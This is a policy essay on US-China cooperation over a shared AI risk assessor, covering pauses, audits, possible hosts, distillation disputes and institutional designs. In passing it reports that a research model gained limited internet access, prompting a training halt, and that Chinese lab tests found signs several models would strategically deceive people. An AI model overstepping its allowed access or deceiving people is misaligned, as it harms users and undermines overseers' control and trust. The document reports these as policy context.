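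OpenAI has shown that a developer can pause its own work. It halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and a new requirement for written, evidence-based arguments that a model is safe. No rival had to match the pause, and a longer one would be a much harder test of the company's willingness to stop.

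Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. A scheme in which developers supply the evidence especially needs to answer this charge. Large companies can afford auditors and resident evaluators that new ones cannot, and a developer that helped to write the assessor's questions could favour those its own models handle well. However, the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's training runs, which suggests that protection from competitors is not its only aim. Rivals could limit the problem by taking evidence from developers but giving them no vote on the questions or the danger thresholds.

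The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check. Their findings could still become the American half of the evidence for a shared assessment. Chinese officials would want similar findings from their own companies, and would have little reason to trust auditors paid by American developers.

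Chinese developers have published less. DeepSeek released its v4 model in April 2026 with documents that left out safeguards common at American laboratories. The Economist suggests that Chinese models may not yet be powerful enough to pose the worst dangers, or that the companies lack the time and money to test for them. State-backed researchers have done more. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models in seven areas of serious risk. It found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs that several would deceive people strategically.

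*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, 2025) describes a new Chinese safety body that includes leading experts but faces obstacles in turning its ambitions into influence. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern.

American testers can download most Chinese models and examine them without permission, whereas Chinese testers can use the leading American models only as hosted services, if at all. China's openness therefore already gives the United States much of what a joint assessment would provide, and Chinese negotiators might reasonably ask for something other than chips in return.

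A jointly trusted assessment would ease some of the competitive pressure that all the developers put on one another. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observes that Silicon Valley's leaders often cite China as their reason for racing, although the strongest pressure seems to come from their American competitors. If she is right, an assessment that only American companies accepted would remove much of the pressure, though it would not meet Amodei's condition that a freeze include China.

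### Possible hosts

The UN panel on AI has Chinese and American members and a mandate from the General Assembly, but the US government voted against it and is unlikely to endorse its findings because Trump opposes global rules. The panel would also need computing power, engineers and access to models, and its mandate provides none of these. It could more easily supply the reading list, the fixed collection of published evidence that every version of the assessor would use.

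National AI security institutes have the engineers to build and run joint assessments. The British and American institutes have already tested a Chinese model together. Governments launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024, but China was not among the first members. MacCarthy and Schonander think the US-Chinese talks could eventually grow into a similar standing network of officials who exchange methods without regulating. But each institute answers to its own government and would have to defend its results to ministers who wanted a different answer.

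A neutral state such as Singapore could offer a building, a secure machine room and staff whom neither side employs. The Singapore Consensus (2025) records researchers' agreement there on which safety work should come first. Singapore would gain influence over a technology that larger countries control. It would probably refuse to decide whether either side had cheated, since it trades with both, so its role would have to end when the assessment was published. It would also have physical access to the machines, the kind of access that secure hardware is worst at resisting.

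A non-governmental body could start soonest because it needs no signed agreement. Unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese technology leaders and retired officials have gone on for years, sometimes in secret, but participants told The Economist that the technical experts needed for real progress are often absent. A non-governmental body could build an open assessor and publish its forecasts, but developers would have no duty to answer its questions.

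Rival governments would read a political message into the location of an assessment body. China has launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and Tsinghua CISS notes that some people in Washington see it as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chip and AI supply chains. Beijing would see a body in Washington, such as the one Hassabis has proposed, in much the same way.

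### Joint work, parallel work or neither

The main dispute is over how much the two countries need to do together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) distinguishes coordination, in which parties that acknowledge a shared view pursue common goals separately and in parallel, from collaboration, in which they pursue those goals jointly.

Sheehan makes the best case for coordination, in a form he calls "AI safety in parallel". He thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible at present. He expects the United States and China each to reduce the risks for the sake of their own security, whatever the other does, and to make the important decisions domestically. Talks are still useful because officials can share tests for dangerous abilities and find out what the other side is doing. If Americans and Chinese knew nothing about each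 other's safety work, both would assume the worst.

He does not ask either side to trust the other's intentions. A conversation can show whether officials have thought hard about a risk, but not whether they will act on it. Karson Elmgren, now at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Economist that if the two countries read the same technical papers and start from similar facts, they "may both take reasonable actions in response".

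The parallel approach works for measures that are worth taking alone. A country that tests its models for the ability to design a pathogen protects its own people even if its rival tests nothing. But a country that stops alone may fall behind. If the danger barely justifies a halt, each government needs a lot of confidence in the other's restraint, and reading the same papers separately would not provide it. Each needs much less confidence when the danger is greater, and a few frank meetings might be enough. So the parallel approach is most likely to fail when warnings first justify a halt. Sheehan accepts that it may not be enough and that governments would then have to adapt quickly.

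Some people want the US-Chinese talks to produce limits on AI. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI and modest ones on America's. Triolo wants the governments to define red lines on cyberattacks, biological security and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander reject both ideas as premature, and would leave red lines until regular exchanges have restored a minimum of trust. A proposal in Lawfare goes further and calls for a jointly owned US-Chinese laboratory. It argues that a country losing a race for decisive weapons may attack before it has lost, so both countries would be safer if they obtained the technology at the same time. A jointly owned risk assessment would require much less, but each side would still have to be willing to let the other's engineers in.

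Sceptics doubt that any joint tool is safe. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University points out that data for monitoring a model's safety is hard to separate from data that would help to build a better one. To avoid this problem, both countries could adopt the same tests and keep the results to themselves. This would protect their secrets, but a shared assessment needs shared results, and each government would have to guess what the other had found.

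Sheehan's rule of thumb is that a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would be worth giving to an adversary. The rule suits methods better than results. It also has a precedent. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes American cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The same caution explains why *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* favours joint work on verification methods and protocols.

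Others think the exercise would be for show. Ryan Fedasiuk, another former Biden official, suggests that China expresses concern about AI safety "to make the Americans look bad". The Geneva meeting and DeepSeek's thin documents fit that view. The Shanghai tests and the compulsory registration system fit it less well, because they take resources and mostly concern China's own models. Suspicion also extends to the United States. In September Trump agreed to the incident channel and said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

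A government would show that it accepts the joint assessments more convincingly through an act that is hard to fake, such as publishing a test result that embarrasses one of its own companies, than through speeches.

### Distillation as a measure of trust

The dispute over distillation gives some idea of how much trust there is. In the spring, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to take frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 8 September three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Chinese officials had defended the practice in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI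 and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

The two governments therefore disagree less about what happened than about whether it was wrong. They also disagree about how much it mattered. One American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. An assessor could help with the factual question of how much it mattered, but not with whether it was wrong.

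Diplomacy continued despite the quarrel. Bessent met the Chinese delegation in New York twelve days after the accusation, and the two presidents agreed on the incident channel within the same month. The governments trust each other enough to warn of accidents, but much less when an arrangement would give one side's engineers regular use of the other's best model. Distillers collect a model's written answers, and an assessor that explains its reasoning at length would produce them. A few hundred questions fixed in advance would yield far less material than a copying campaign needs, so limiting the number of questions would protect the model's owner as well as the secrets in the evidence.

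### Three routes

The technical designs for an assessor can be combined in several ways, but someone has to own the resulting system, and there are three main arrangements for this.

| | Joint tool | Matched national tools | Third-party tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Engineers from both countries, adapting an open model together | Each government's own institute, with a model from its own country | A neutral state's institute or a non-governmental body, with an open model |
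| Operator | A joint staff, with a copy in each capital | Each government at home, on the same date | The host, with observers from both sides |
| Data access | Public evidence at first; secrets only if both sides come to trust sealed hardware | The same public evidence for both; each side's secrets stay at home | Public evidence and whatever developers volunteer |
| Who must sign | Both governments, before building starts and again to accept a finding | Both governments, for the questions, the date and the way to compare answers | Only the host to begin; both governments for a finding to count |
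| First point of failure | One side withholds its good models or walks out over another dispute | The answers differ and each government believes its own | Developers send nothing new, or one government decides the host favours the other |

The joint tool would create the strongest common knowledge, since each side would have watched the other build it. But it would also require the most trust before it had produced anything, and the restrictions on Mythos suggest that Washington would not agree to it in the near future.

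The matched route fits the present talks best. It adds only one step to what Sheehan and Elmgren already recommend. Both governments would answer the same questions and publish on the same day. If the answers agreed, each government would have stated its estimate to the other, using a model it trusts. If they differed, officials could trace the gap to a particular assumption. The danger is that nobody would bother to trace it, and that two conflicting national reports would harden both positions.

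Third parties can work on an assessor without waiting for either government. Some of China's biggest developers, including Baidu, have already adopted open-source code from Anthropic that governs how AI agents communicate, without a treaty requiring it. A well-made open assessor might spread in the same way, first among researchers and then among officials who find it convenient. Its forecasts of AI progress would also build up a public track record, which the other two arrangements would need but lack.

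The two governments are aiming for less than this. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. At Miami, the two governments could reasonably ask for a list of ten questions and a date on which both would answer. Ding expects real momentum only after a tragic accident, as with the safety standards that followed the Bhopal chemical leak in 1984 and the Chernobyl reactor fire in 1986. If AI causes such an accident, officials will have days to agree on what went wrong and whether to stop, which will be much easier if both sides have already used the same questions on something less urgent.
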